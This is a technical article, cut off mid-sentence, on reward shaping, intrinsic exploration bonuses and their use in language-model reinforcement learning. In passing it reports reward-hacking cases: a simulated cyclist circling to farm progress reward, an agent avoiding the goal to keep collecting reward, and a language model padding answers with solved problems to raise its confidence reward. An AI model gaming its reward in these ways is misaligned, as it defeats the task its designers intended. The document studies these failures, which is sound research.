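Before the caterpillar bites the bush it has reached, its position is worth 637. If a bite reveals food, the position is worth 3,000, so the information is worth 2,363. If the bush is bare, the position is worth 394 and the information is worth −243. Weighted by the probability of each outcome, the information is worth about +18 on average. A single discovery can lower the agent's prospects, but an ideal learner never expects to lose by learning something for free, since it could always act as it would have without the information.

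An hour of watching TV makes the agent's history longer, but the value of information stays at zero if nothing on the screen helps with the task. Information gain, by contrast, counts every bit equally, so an agent rewarded for it may spend its time learning facts about the environment that have no bearing on its task.

The split also helps sort the extra rewards that designers use. Visit counts, prediction errors and information gain are proxies for the value of information. A reward for approaching a goal in plain view is a proxy for the value of opportunity, since the agent learns nothing by getting closer. A penalty for surprise corrects an estimate of opportunity that is too high. It would keep a driverless taxi away from erratic drivers, but if changing advertisements also counted as surprising, the taxi would take needless detours around Times Square. Each of these rewards helps to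 the extent that it tracks the true value in the agent's environment.

### Rewards that cancel

No practical bonus tracks that value perfectly, so designers would like one that does no lasting harm when it is wrong. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell found a suitable form in 1999. The designer gives each state a score φ(s), called its potential, and at every step the agent receives the discounted change in the score:

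F = γφ(s′) − φ(s)

Over T steps, the discounted sum of these rewards is

[γφ(s₁) − φ(s₀)] + γ[γφ(s₂) − φ(s₁)] + … + γ^(T−1)[γφ(s_T) − φ(s_(T−1))] = γ^T·φ(s_T) − φ(s₀)

Every potential between the first and the last is added once and subtracted once with the same discount, so these terms cancel and only the first and last remain. If the task goes on forever and the potentials are bounded, the last term shrinks to zero. This leaves −φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. The return of every policy from that start therefore changes by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same.

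Episodes that end need one more condition, because the agent's actions can affect which state it ends in. *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) explains that the final term must not depend on those actions. The usual solution, which Marek Grześ set out in 2017, is to give every terminal state a potential of zero.

The three-step corridor described earlier is worth 8.1 with γ = 0.9, and the side door is worth 5. Suppose the three positions have potentials of 1, 2 and 3, and both exits have a potential of 0. Walking the corridor earns shaping rewards of 0.8, 0.7 and −3, which have a discounted sum of −1. Taking the side door earns a shaping reward of 0 − 1 = −1. The two returns fall to 7.1 and 4, so the corridor is still better by 3.1. If the state behind the side door had a potential of 4 instead, taking the door would earn a shaping reward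 of 0.9 × 4 − 1 = 2.6, for a return of 7.6. The best policy would then change, because 7.6 is more than the corridor's 7.1.

The cancellation also prevents an agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly. In 1998 Randløv and Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist with an extra reward for progress toward a goal, and it learned to ride in circles to keep earning that reward. With a potential, the cyclist would lose the reward it had gained by approaching the goal when it moved away again.

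Ng, Harada and Russell also proved that, among rewards that depend only on a single step, no other form leaves the best policy unchanged in every possible environment, though another form may do so in a particular one.

In simple Q-learning, shaping with a potential φ has the same effect as using φ to set the initial Q values. Bahrpeyma describes a 2003 result by Eric Wiewiora, who compared an agent that receives the shaping reward and starts with Q values of zero with one that receives no shaping reward and starts with Q values of φ(s). The two behave identically as long as they choose actions by comparing Q values within a state, as ε-greedy agents do. The potential influences what the agent tries early on, and experience then corrects the initial estimates.

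A novelty score changes while the agent learns, so the potential has to change too. In 2012 Devlin and Kudenko showed that the sum still telescopes if each step uses the score from when the agent left s and the score from when it arrived in s′. Bahrpeyma warns that programs that replay stored experience can break this pairing by updating the second score but not the first.

### A tempting false proof

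A reward that depends only on the state can change which policies are optimal. This is easy to miss because a potential is also a function of the state. *Mixture of Autoencoder Experts Guidance using Unlabeled and Incomplete Data for Exploration* (Malomgré and Simoens, 2025), a paper on rewards derived from expert behavior, includes an appendix with a mistaken proof that no state-only reward can alter the set of optimal policies.

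The proof starts from a correct equation. A policy's value under the combined reward is its task value plus its intrinsic value:

V_total = V_env + V_int

The error is the appendix's next step, the claim that V_int can't affect how policies compare because the intrinsic reward doesn't depend on the agent's action. The action determines which state comes next, so a policy that heads for states with high intrinsic reward has a higher V_int than one that avoids them. V_int therefore doesn't drop out of the comparison. In potential-based shaping, the agent receives changes in a score, so a gain on one step cancels a loss on another. This cancellation doesn't happen when the agent receives the score itself at every step.

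The same appendix then describes a pitfall that is in fact a counterexample. Six states lie in a row. Each of the first three gives an intrinsic reward of 1, and the last gives an intrinsic reward of 1 and a task reward of 10, then ends the episode. An agent that walks straight to the end collects at most 14. With γ = 0.99, the discount factor in the paper's experiments, an agent that steps back and forth between the first two states collects 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. Adding the intrinsic reward to the task reward therefore changes the best policy from one that walks to the end to one that never gets there.

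The same scores would be harmless if they were used as potentials, with zero for the final state. Stepping back and forth would then earn −0.01 per step, which adds up to −1 over time, and walking to the end would also earn −1.

In the main text, Malomgré and Simoens add the condition that the intrinsic reward decays to zero. With that condition, the optimal policies are the same in the end, but this is true of any intrinsic reward, whether or not it depends only on the state. Their experimental results don't depend on the proof.

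### Charging the bonus back

Novelty and surprise bonuses don't come as changes in a score, so they need converting. Forbes, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Reward Shaping For Intrinsic Motivation*, noticed that any series of bonuses is already close to the right form. Let U_t be the discounted sum of the bonuses from step t to the end of the episode. Then the bonus at step t is

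F_t = U_t − γU_(t+1)

This is potential-based shaping with φ_t = −U_t. The agent doesn't need to know U_t in advance, because it receives only the difference. However, the bonuses still to come depend on what the agent does, so the end terms don't drop out. The method, Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation (PBIM), fixes this by subtracting all the bonuses at the last step, each scaled up to offset discounting. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the agent receives a bonus of 1 on each of the first three steps of a four-step episode. The amount subtracted on the fourth step is 1/0.9³ + 1/0.9² + 1/0.9 ≈ 3.72. Discounted to the start of the episode, this is 2.71, the same as the discounted total of the three bonuses.

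The bonuses therefore add nothing to the return of a complete episode, whatever the agent does. They can guide exploration only because the agent learns about a nearby bonus at once, while the deduction at the end of the episode takes many updates to propagate back through the value function. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, consider this delay an advantage of the method. An agent that could plan perfectly would ignore the bonuses from the start.

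The proof assumes that the bonus at each step doesn't depend on the agent's later actions. This holds for most bonuses, including ICM and RND, but not for most rewards based on empowerment.

The deduction at the end of the episode can also mislead the agent for a while. If the bonuses are positive, the end of the episode looks bad to the agent and the beginning looks good, which is usually the opposite of what an explorer should learn. A normalized version of PBIM reduces this problem by subtracting the average bonus at each step, so that both the bonuses and the final deduction average zero. In two small environments, one with a key and a locked door and one with a cliff, PBIM kept agents from settling on a worse policy and sometimes made them learn faster.

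The second of these papers generalizes PBIM to Generalized Reward Matching (GRM), in which the program can charge a bonus back at any later step, or in installments. It must charge the full amount by the end of the episode, and never before the agent has earned it. With a delay of one step, the agent receives

F_t − F_(t−1)/γ

so it earns something only when the bonus is rising. With no delay, the charge cancels the bonus immediately and the agent receives nothing at all. Forbes and colleagues prove that GRM covers every potential-based reward that preserves the optimal policies.

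*Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (Forbes, Wang and colleagues, 2025) gave these conversions a harder test by applying them to RND on Montezuma's Revenge. Agents trained with PBIM never earned any task reward, because the penalty that cancels each bonus grows by a factor of 1/γ per step. With γ = 0.99, a bonus of 1 on the first step of a 1,000-step episode becomes a penalty of about 23,000 on the last. GRM worked best with a delay of one step, but even then it scored significantly lower than plain RND.

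The same study tried a schedule that lowered the weight on the bonus to zero halfway through training. The agent did well at first, but its score fell quickly as the weight approached zero and never recovered. The guarantee therefore began to apply at about the time the score dropped.

*BAMDP Shaping* raises another objection to canceling the bonus at the end of an episode. An agent that learns a key's location in one game can use that knowledge in the next, so the discovery keeps its value after the episode ends. PBIM cancels the bonus as if the discovery had become worthless. This doesn't erase what the network has learned, but it removes the lasting incentive to finish an episode knowing more than before. Burda and colleagues had a related reason for letting RND's intrinsic return continue past "game over".

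### Correcting the bonus only where it misleads

Keeping the best policy unchanged does not require canceling the whole bonus. It is enough that the bonus never makes a worse action look better than the best one, and the total bonus can otherwise vary from policy to policy. Forbes and colleagues use this freedom in Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Shaping (ADOPS).

Like the original RND agent, the program estimates task return and intrinsic return separately. Let A_E be an action's task advantage over the policy's average, and A_I its intrinsic advantage, including the bonus it has just earned. The program then adjusts the bonus in two cases:

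- If A_E is negative but A_E + A_I is not, it lowers the bonus until the sum is just below zero.
- If A_E is zero or positive but A_E + A_I is negative, it raises the bonus until the sum is zero.

Suppose an action has a task advantage of −0.3 and an intrinsic advantage of +0.8, for a sum of +0.5. ADOPS lowers the bonus by slightly more than 0.5, so the action becomes less probable instead of more probable. If the intrinsic advantage were only +0.1, the sum would already be negative and ADOPS would leave the bonus unchanged.

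With these adjustments, an action is worse than the policy's average under the combined reward exactly when it is worse than average for the task. Getting from there to the best policy also requires assuming that training settles only on "stable" policies. Roughly, a policy is stable if the algorithm would not switch from it to one that differs in a single action in a single state. Unlike PBIM and GRM, the method doesn't need episodes that end, and it places no conditions on the original bonus.

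The proof uses exact values, but in practice the agent has only estimates. Before the agent has found much task reward, its estimates may be wrong about which actions are worse, and the correction could then remove the bonus from an action the agent needs to try. Forbes and colleagues therefore also tested a variant called ADOPES, which starts with no correction and phases it in during training.

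All the versions they tested had higher average scores than plain RND on Montezuma's Revenge, and the improvement was statistically significant for ADOPES (p = 0.038, with 20 runs of each method). ADOPES and the schedule both start with the full bonus and no correction. In the second half of training, the schedule gives no bonus, but ADOPES still gives one wherever it doesn't conflict with the estimated task values.

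### Potentials that score what the agent knows

The objection about discoveries that keep their value suggests a different solution, which is to attach the potential to the agent's knowledge. *BAMDP Shaping* defines a reward of this kind, called a BAMPF, as

F = γφ(h_t) − φ(h_(t−1))

The potential φ now depends on the agent's whole history, such as the number of different states it has ever visited. Its value carries over into the next episode.

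The paper proves two theorems about such rewards. The first concerns meta-reinforcement learning, in which an outer program trains a network over a series of unfamiliar environments, adjusting it to collect more reward while it learns each one. Over the learner's whole life in an environment, the potentials cancel just as before, so the best learner under the shaped reward is also the best under the task reward. Conversely, for any reward that lacks this form, there is some problem in which the best learner under the shaped reward is not the best for the task.

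The researchers tested this with pairs of levers, one paying out with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.1. The learner had ten pulls and didn't know which lever was which. Without shaping, the networks at first switched between levers too much, and training gradually corrected this. The researchers then set the potential to the number of pulls on whichever lever had paid out first. The networks learned to exploit sooner and still reached the best strategy. But when the outer program used the same count directly as a reward, training settled on a network that exploited too heavily. If the bad lever paid out first, the network got the highest shaped return by continuing to pull it, whatever it paid afterward. The potential discouraged exploration, which shows that the theorem isn't specific to curiosity.

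The second theorem covers ordinary reinforcement learning, where a program trains one policy for one environment. It requires a potential that is bounded and never decreases during training. Over an episode of N steps, the shaping rewards add up to

γ^N·φ(h_end) − φ(h_start)

The second term is fixed when the episode begins, so a policy can gain an advantage only by raising φ before the episode ends. Because φ is bounded and never falls, it must eventually level off. For any ε > 0, there is a point in training after which φ can rise by less than ε, and from then on a policy that is best under the shaped reward is within ε of the best for the task. This guarantee comes partly from the reward's form and partly from fading, since it holds only once φ has almost no room left to rise.

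The shaping reward doesn't go to zero. In one experiment, an agent chose among 100 levers, only one of which gave a reward, of 10. The potential was the number of different levers tried so far, and γ was 0.9. After n levers, pulling an old one gives a shaping reward of 0.9n − n = −0.1n, and pulling a new one gives 0.9(n + 1) − n = 0.9 − 0.1n, which is always 0.9 more. Once the agent has tried all 100, every pull gives a shaping reward of −10, which doesn't affect the choice because it is the same for every lever.

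With this reward, the agents tried more levers on average than agents that used ε-greedy exploration, and they still learned to pull the paying lever every time. Other agents, which received a bonus of ten times the entropy of their last ten pulls, kept switching between the paying lever and the others. If the program measures entropy in natural logarithms, pulling ten different levers in a row would give them a bonus of about 23, more than twice what the paying lever gives.

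The constant negative reward is why the theorem also requires all episodes to have the same length. If the agent could end an episode early, it would avoid some of the negative rewards. A program can correct for this by adding the rewards for the missing steps when the episode ends.

The researchers made this correction in Mountain Car, a standard test problem in which a car starts at the bottom of a valley and must reach a flag on one of the slopes. The engine is too weak to drive straight up, so the car has to gain momentum by first climbing the opposite slope. Each step costs 1, and an episode lasts at most 200 steps. The study compared three ways to use the car's distance from the lowest point:

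- As a **plain reward**, distance got the car farther up the slopes early in training. But the agent then learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it would end the episode and stop the reward.
- As an **ordinary potential**, it left the best policy unchanged but didn't help the agent learn. A likely reason is that the car loses shaping reward whenever it rolls back down, which it must do to gain momentum.
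- As a **potential over the agent's history**, the score was the greatest distance so far, smoothed so that a single lucky run didn't count fully. Rolling back no longer lowered the score. The agent explored farther and learned to reach the flag sooner than without shaping.

The last score is a good stand-in for the value of information in this problem, but only because the designers already knew that getting farther from the bottom mattered.

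Curiosity rewards are harder to convert, because prediction error can go up as well as down. *BAMDP Shaping* proposes splitting such a reward in two. One part is an ordinary potential that measures how unfamiliar a state is to a fixed model. The other is a potential over the agent's history, equal to the best accuracy its world model has reached so far on a fixed set of examples. The agent can't keep raising either one by watching a noisy TV.

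One test had eight states, with a TV near the start and a task reward in the last state. Ordinary curiosity with a high enough weight made the agent watch the TV permanently, while the converted reward helped it reach the task reward sooner than with no bonus. The test was favorable to the converted reward, though, because the designers set the fixed model's errors by hand and made them largest in the half of the states that included the task reward.

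### What the guarantees leave open

Potential-based shaping preserves the order of all policies, not only the best one, because it shifts every return by the same amount. A learner close to the best under the shaped reward is therefore equally close to the best for the task. But training improves the current policy using limited experience, and these theorems don't determine which policy it ends with. They also don't imply that shaping helps, since a bonus of zero leaves the best policy unchanged too. On Montezuma's Revenge, an agent trained with PBIM, which also leaves the best policy unchanged, never earned a point, while plain RND did much better without that guarantee.

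The guarantee also depends on the agent taking the whole future into account. If it looks only k steps ahead, the end term γ^k·φ can lead it to choose actions that reach a high potential at step k. *BAMDP Shaping* proves that the task return the agent loses over those k steps is at most 2γ^k times the largest potential. With γ = 0.9 and potentials of up to 10, the limit is about 7 for an agent that looks ten steps ahead and 0.1 for one that looks fifty.

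According to Bahrpeyma, Müller and Kudenko found in 2025 that adding the same constant to every potential measurably improved the results of shaping in deep reinforcement learning, although in theory this should not change how policies compare. Bahrpeyma also notes that the theorems concern the decision problem and not the learning algorithm, so they don't cover the effects of estimating values with a network or of replaying old experience.

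ADOPS gives a weaker guarantee about imperfect policies than potential-based shaping does. It ensures that the bonus doesn't turn a worse-than-average action into a better-than-average one, but the bonus can still determine which of the worse actions the agent tries more often. And when several policies are equally good for the task, even if all of them are guaranteed to remain optimal, the bonus can still influence which one the agent learns by changing what the agent experiences during training.

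## Exploration bonuses in the training of language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After training it to predict existing text, developers often train it further with reinforcement learning, for example on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. Since 2025, several research groups have added exploration bonuses to this second stage. Developers find it harder here to keep a bonus from influencing the finished policy, because the network that explores is normally the one people later use.

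### Learning from checkable answers

*Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this training in the usual reinforcement learning terms. The state is the question plus the text written so far, an action is the choice of the next token, and the policy is the language model. The next state is the current state with the chosen token added, so all the randomness comes from the policy. The reward is usually zero until the answer is complete.

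A widely used algorithm is group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, the program samples a group of answers from the current model and gives each one a reward, such as 1 if it is correct and 0 if it is wrong. It then turns the rewards into advantages:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Suppose two of eight answers are correct. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. The update raises the probability of every token in the correct answers and lowers it for every token in the wrong ones. GRPO needs no value function because it compares each answer with the others in the group. But if all eight answers are correct, or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

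This training makes models' answers more accurate but less varied. In *Outcome-based Exploration for LLM Reasoning*, Song, Kempe and Munos (2025) compared models during GRPO training with the original models, drawing the same number of answers from each. The GRPO-trained models solved training questions faster at first, but eventually they had solved fewer than the original models. They also gave fewer different answers to questions they had never solved. Those questions had produced no advantages to learn from, so Song and colleagues conclude that the loss of variety spread from the solved questions to the unsolved ones.

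Variety in a model's answers matters because people can sample several and pick the best. Researchers therefore report both single-attempt accuracy and pass@k, the share of questions for which at least one of k attempts is correct.

### One network explores and goes into use

The methods in this section don't train a separate task policy. A second policy would require a second copy of the language model, and learning from the explorer's text would require importance weights to correct for the difference between the two policies. Each token is an action, so if the task policy were 1% more likely than the explorer to choose each token in a 1,000-token answer, the importance weight for the whole answer would be 1.01^1000, or about 21,000. Yang and colleagues list off-policy training with a value function among the approaches largely unexplored for language models.

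A bonus in GRPO therefore changes the weights of the model that people will use, and the change depends on what the program counts as new.

The most literal approach treats every partial text as a state. Gao, Pan and colleagues (2025) found in *Navigate the Unknown* that this severely hurt performance. Five answers of 253 to 701 tokens contain 2,434 partial texts, most of them short, because only the longer answers reach the later token positions. The network that measures novelty therefore receives too few long texts, and running it at every token takes a lot of compute.

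Comparing whole lines of reasoning avoids this but requires a measure of similarity. In *CDE*, Dai, Song and colleagues (2025) tried converting each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and counting how many answers fell into the same region. Most fell into the same or neighboring regions, so the counts hardly distinguished different lines of reasoning.

Final answers are much easier to count. Song and colleagues found fewer than 50 different answers per question on average, even after drawing many samples. The drawback is that two very different arguments count as the same if they reach the same answer.

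### Rewarding answers the model finds unlikely

Dai and colleagues' method, Curiosity-Driven Exploration (CDE), has two bonuses. The first is based on perplexity, a measure of how improbable the model found its own text:

B = −(1/T)·Σ log π(o_t | question, earlier tokens)

T is the number of tokens in the answer, and π is the probability the model gave to each token o_t. The bonus is 0.11 if every token had a probability of 0.9, and 0.69 if every token had a probability of 0.5. The formula resembles the surprise bonus for the next state, but adding a token to a text has only one possible result, so this bonus measures how unlikely the model's own choices were.

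The program caps this bonus at a fraction of the task reward. Suppose correct answers score 1, wrong answers score −1, and the cap is 0.25. An unusual correct answer can score up to 1.25, and an unusual wrong answer only up to −0.75. Training therefore favors correct answers to which the model gave low probability, and most strongly discourages wrong answers to which it gave high probability. An entropy bonus can't do this, because it depends on the whole distribution of possible next tokens and is the same whichever token the model picks.

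The second bonus needs a value function, so Dai and colleagues use it with PPO instead of GRPO. They train several value estimates on different random parts of the data and reward the model where the estimates disagree. Under simplifying assumptions, this disagreement approximates a count-based bonus, and its average fell steadily during training, as a count-based bonus would.

They tested both bonuses on Qwen3-4B-Base, an open model with four billion parameters. The perplexity bonus raised GRPO's average accuracy on one attempt, over four sets of mathematics problems, from 48.2% to 50.6%. The other bonus raised PPO's from 46.5% to 48.6% with sixteen value estimates, but only to 46.6% with two.

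The perplexity bonus also kept the model's confidence informative. Early in ordinary GRPO training, the model was more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones, but this difference gradually disappeared. With the bonus, the difference lasted throughout training.

A smaller study, *SuS* (Kashirskiy and Makarov, 2026), found no benefit from a perplexity reward when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school word problems. Accuracy was 12.1% with one attempt and 37.1% with five, with or without the reward. The study's own bonus, which compares embeddings of the question and the answer and also rewards results that differ from a predictor's forecast, raised these figures to 14.2% and 46.8%. The test set had 200 problems, so the gain with one attempt amounts to about four problems.

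### Rewarding novelty in wrong answers or in right ones

Gao and colleagues' method, i-MENTOR (later renamed IMAGINE), applies random network distillation (RND) to each complete answer. RND measures novelty by the error in predicting the output of a fixed random network. Only wrong answers receive the novelty bonus. A hard question often yields a group of answers that are all wrong, from which GRPO learns nothing, so the bonus is meant to encourage the model to try something else.

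In such a group, the model learns only from novelty. In a mixed group, the bonus can outweigh the task reward. If two of eight answers are correct, a wrong answer has an advantage of −0.58, so any bonus above 0.58 makes that answer more probable.

Even so, i-MENTOR improved accuracy, especially on the hardest of three training tasks. Using a model with three billion parameters, Gao and colleagues raised accuracy from 80.8% to 82.5% on grade-school problems and from 38.7% to 47.4% on a puzzle that requires combining four numbers to reach a target.

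*ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) rewards novelty only in correct answers. The bonus is 1 minus the answer's highest similarity to other answers to the same question, as measured by embeddings. An answer with a similarity of 0.9 to the most similar other answer therefore earns 0.1. The bonus is most useful for easy questions, where every answer in the group is correct and would otherwise earn the same reward, leaving GRPO no basis for favoring one over another. For hard questions, ExTra finds the partial answer that the model wrote with the least uncertainty and has the model continue from there.

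Hu and colleagues tested these two parts separately on a model with 1.7 billion parameters. The novelty reward alone raised average accuracy by 4.0 points with one attempt and 4.2 points with sixteen. Continuing from partial answers raised accuracy by 0.9 points with one attempt but lowered it by 1.2 points with sixteen, probably because it concentrated the search on fewer lines of reasoning. With sixteen attempts, combining the two parts raised accuracy by more than the sum of their separate effects. On a second model, the full method raised accuracy by 1.0 point with one attempt and 2.6 points with sixteen.

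| Bonus and test | One attempt, GRPO → with bonus | Many attempts, GRPO → with bonus |
|---|---|---|
| CDE's perplexity bonus, AIME 2024 | 20.8% → 23.3% | 41.9% → 48.5% (16 attempts) |
| i-MENTOR, AIME 2024 | 30.0% → 36.7% | 33.3% → 40.0% (32 attempts) |
| ExTra, average of six tests | 47.1% → 52.0% | 66.4% → 73.2% (16 attempts) |

AIME is an American mathematics contest with 30 questions a year, so i-MENTOR's gain on it is two questions. Because the three studies used different models and training data, the table can't show which bonus is best. It does show that none of the bonuses increased variety at the expense of accuracy on a single attempt.

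### Counting final answers

Song and colleagues reward final answers that the model has rarely given before:

b = min(1, 1/√N)

N is the number of times the model has given that answer to that question. The program updates only the probabilities of the reasoning, not those of the final answer, to stop the model from writing odd answers just to collect the bonus.

Song and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen-2.5-7B-Base with this simple bonus. It helped both models solve more training questions but didn't consistently improve their test scores. Song and colleagues suspect that the bonus makes the model repeat mistakes. In a game with random outcomes, repeating an action gives a better estimate of its value. But a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is wrong every time, and the model still receives a bonus of 0.5 the fourth time it gives that answer.

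Their improved version subtracts a constant from the bonus. With a constant of 0.5, an answer earns 0.5 the first time, nothing the fourth time and −0.4 the hundredth time. Because this could also penalize a correct answer that the model gives often, the program sets the bonus to zero whenever the whole group is correct. This version improved test scores for both models and had the best pass@k in most settings, for k from 1 to 32. The Llama model trained with ordinary GRPO was worse after 700 steps than after 100, and the improved version reduced this decline.

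Exploring widely during training doesn't guarantee variety afterward. A model could earn the bonus by giving the same rare answer eight times in one group and a different rare answer eight times in the next. Song and colleagues therefore also tried a penalty for repeating an answer within a group. In groups of eight, the resulting model averaged 5.4 different answers to unsolved questions, compared with 4.8 for ordinary GRPO. For solved questions, both averaged about 2.3. Models trained with the penalty generally solved fewer training questions than those trained with the count-based bonus, but by the end of training they scored better when allowed many attempts.

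Unlike the bonuses used in games, this penalty is meant to have a lasting effect, because its designers want the finished model to keep giving varied answers. An agent that has found the best route through a maze no longer needs variety, so its designer wants the effect of the bonus to end.

### Three ways to limit a bonus

These methods use three main devices to stop a bonus from taking over the policy.

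ExTra and SuS give the bonus only to correct answers, so the model can't earn it with answers that are novel but wrong. But the bonus may still favor unusual methods that are less accurate. Suppose a correct answer earns a reward of 1, plus a bonus of 0.5 if the method is unusual. A familiar method that is right 90% of the time has an expected reward of 0.9, while an unusual one that is right 70% of the time has an expected reward of 0.7 × 1.5 = 1.05. In ExTra, average accuracy on one attempt was 52.0% at the default bonus weight of 1 but 41.6% at a weight of 5, well below ordinary GRPO.

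i-MENTOR and ExTra **add the bonus after group normalization**, the step that turns rewards into advantages. If the bonus comes first, normalization can magnify it enormously. Suppose all four answers in a group are correct, three earn a weighted bonus of 0.001, and the fourth earns 0.002. After normalization, the fourth has an advantage of 1.73 and the others have −0.58. The model then learns to avoid three correct answers as strongly as it would avoid wrong ones, because of a difference of a thousandth. When the program adds the bonuses afterward, the four advantages are just 0.001, 0.001, 0.001 and 0.002.

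The third device, used in CDE, is to **let the bonus decay**. It is the only one of the three that removes the bonus from the objective, if its weight reaches zero.

### After the bonus stops

Dai and colleagues compared several schedules for the weight on the perplexity bonus:

| Schedule | Average accuracy, one attempt |
|---|---|
| No bonus | 48.2% |
| Constant weight | 48.2% |
| Linear decay | 48.7% |
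| Cosine decay | 49.7% |
| High weight, then abrupt removal | 50.6% |

The model whose bonus was removed abruptly finished 2.4 points ahead of the model that never had one, although both were learning from task reward alone by the end. The bonus therefore seems to have changed the model's weights in a useful way that lasted after its removal, though the scores come without margins of error. On Montezuma's Revenge, by contrast, Forbes and colleagues' agent lost its score as the weight on its RND bonus fell to zero.

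The comparison doesn't show which effects of the bonus lasted after it was removed. The model may have learned more ways to solve problems, which it now uses only because they work. It may also have kept some preference for unlikely text. Dai and colleagues tracked the randomness of the model's token choices, which kept fluctuating when the bonus had a constant weight and was steadier when they removed the bonus. This suggests that at least some of the bonus's effect on randomness ended when the bonus did.

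A direct test would start with two copies of a model and train only one with a bonus. Both would then train on task reward alone, and researchers would check whether the first copy still preferred unfamiliar methods when familiar ones were equally accurate. None of the studies of these four methods includes such a test. ExTra's novelty reward, for example, remained active throughout training.

### Confidence as the only reward

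Some rewards for language models are intrinsic in the sense that the model supplies them, but they have nothing to do with exploration. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, introduce Intuitor, which uses GRPO but replaces the check for correctness with the model's own confidence:

u = (1/T)·Σ KL(U ‖ p_t)

U gives every possible token the same probability, and p_t is the model's distribution at step t. The reward is zero if the model has no preference among tokens and grows as its preferences become stronger. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 give a reward of 0.51. CDE's perplexity bonus has the opposite effect because it rewards the model for writing text it found improbable.

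Intuitor has no task reward that could take over later. Confidence is what the designers want the model to learn, in the hope that confident answers are usually better ones. Zhao and colleagues trained a model with three billion parameters on mathematics problems, without giving it any correct answers:

| Test | Original model | GRPO | Intuitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 67.3% | 82.6% | 79.2% |
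| MATH500 (mathematics) | 54.4% | 63.6% | 61.2% |
| LiveCodeBench (writing code) | 9.3% | 8.5% | 15.3% |
| CRUXEval-O (predicting what code does) | 23.6% | 34.1% | 41.6% |

Intuitor came close to GRPO in mathematics and did better on code, which neither model had trained on. Some of the gain probably came from learning to answer in the expected way. Before Intuitor training, a smaller model produced repetitive nonsense when given chat-style prompts and scored 0.2% on GSM8K. After training, it scored 71.1%.

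Training collapsed when Zhao and colleagues used a frozen copy of the original model to score confidence. After about 100 updates, the model being trained learned to add an extra problem that it had already solved to the end of each answer. This raised its confidence score, but its answers became much longer and its accuracy collapsed. The problem didn't appear when the current model, which changed during training, did the scoring. Training also collapsed when they optimized confidence directly, without GRPO's comparison within groups, and when they replaced the confidence reward with a reward for low entropy or with random numbers.

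The effect of the reward is visible in the finished policy. Models trained with Intuitor were more confident in their answers overall than models trained with GRPO, and their confidence better distinguished correct answers from wrong ones.

### Whether any of this is curiosity

Amayuelas, Piękos and colleagues (2026), in *Sampling Is Not Curiosity*, argue that researchers should stop using the word "curiosity" for methods that only make a model's output more varied. One of the paper's co-authors is Jürgen Schmidhuber, who introduced curiosity rewards in 1990. By their definition, a curious agent:

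- predicts how its environment will respond to its actions;
- improves those predictions from what it observes during the current episode;
- chooses actions partly because it expects to learn from them;
- keeps what it has learned after the text it is working from is gone.

An agent that investigates questions of its own choosing meets a fifth condition, which they reserve for open-ended curiosity.

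They say CDE fails the first condition because perplexity measures the model's uncertainty about its own text. This is fair for the perplexity bonus but less clearly true of CDE's other bonus, which is based on value estimates. Those estimates predict the score an answer will receive, and that score comes from outside the model. Either way, CDE fails the second condition, because the model's weights change between episodes and not while it is working on a problem.

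A language model's predictions improve as it reads more during an episode, which could be counted as learning. Amayuelas and colleagues accept that this may satisfy the first two conditions. But the model doesn't choose its actions to improve its predictions, and the improvement disappears when the text is no longer available to it.

Their proposed test for the third condition is also relevant to whether a bonus drops out. When two actions are about equally good for the task, a curious agent should prefer the more informative one, and this preference should disappear when researchers switch off the intrinsic signal. The test works for a system that calculates the signal while choosing. But if a training bonus had left the same preference in a model's weights, switching off the bonus after training would not remove the preference.

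In June 2026, Elmoznino, Bhardwaj and colleagues tried to build curiosity on a model's ability to learn from its context (*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?*). They freeze a sequence model, the kind of network that underlies language models, and train a separate policy to collect observations for it. The reward for an observation is how much better the frozen model predicts the rest of the episode with that observation in its context than without it.

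Ideally this reward would equal information gain about the rules of the environment. Elmoznino and colleagues prove that no reward calculated from a finite number of the model's predictions can equal this information gain in every environment where actions change the state and outcomes are partly random. This is because an observation can improve predictions without revealing anything about the rules. For example, someone who already knows exactly how a maze works can still predict their next position better after seeing where they are now. In an environment with no randomness, ordinary surprise equals information gain on average, so it can serve as the reward.

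The method also works when each result depends only on the chosen action and the hidden rules, as in a series of separate experiments. In that case the reward approaches information gain as the series gets longer, and the trained policies explored optimally in controlled tests. The policy receives no task reward. Its designers train it across many environments so that it keeps exploring in new ones, where the reward is no longer calculated.

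## What exploration leaves in the policy after its reward is gone

An intrinsic reward can affect what a policy learns even after the reward is removed from training. Suppose two task policies learn by Q-learning from task reward alone, one using the experience of an explorer that received a novelty bonus and the other using the experience of an explorer that moved at random. Neither policy's updates include intrinsic reward, but they still differ because the bonus influenced which states and actions the first explorer recorded. With a table of values and complete data, this difference would eventually disappear, but a neural network has to generalize from whatever its explorer recorded.

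After the exploration bonus is removed, the agent may keep knowledge, such as accurate values for places off its usual route, or a skill, such as balancing on two legs. It may also keep a habit, such as responding to a cue that is reliable only on familiar routes, or a preference for novelty, which leads it to choose the less familiar of two options that are equally good for the task. The agent still pursues what the bonus rewarded only if it keeps this preference.

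### Knowledge of places off the route

Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023), in *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on a 5 × 5 grid. Each agent always started in one corner, and the goal was at the other end of the same edge. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 2, and every other step gave a reward of −0.04. After 1,000 episodes, the researchers started each agent in the corner diagonally opposite the goal. The agents stored their values in a table, so they could not estimate the value of an unfamiliar square from a similar one.

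Some agents explored with the ε-greedy rule. Others chose the action with the highest value of

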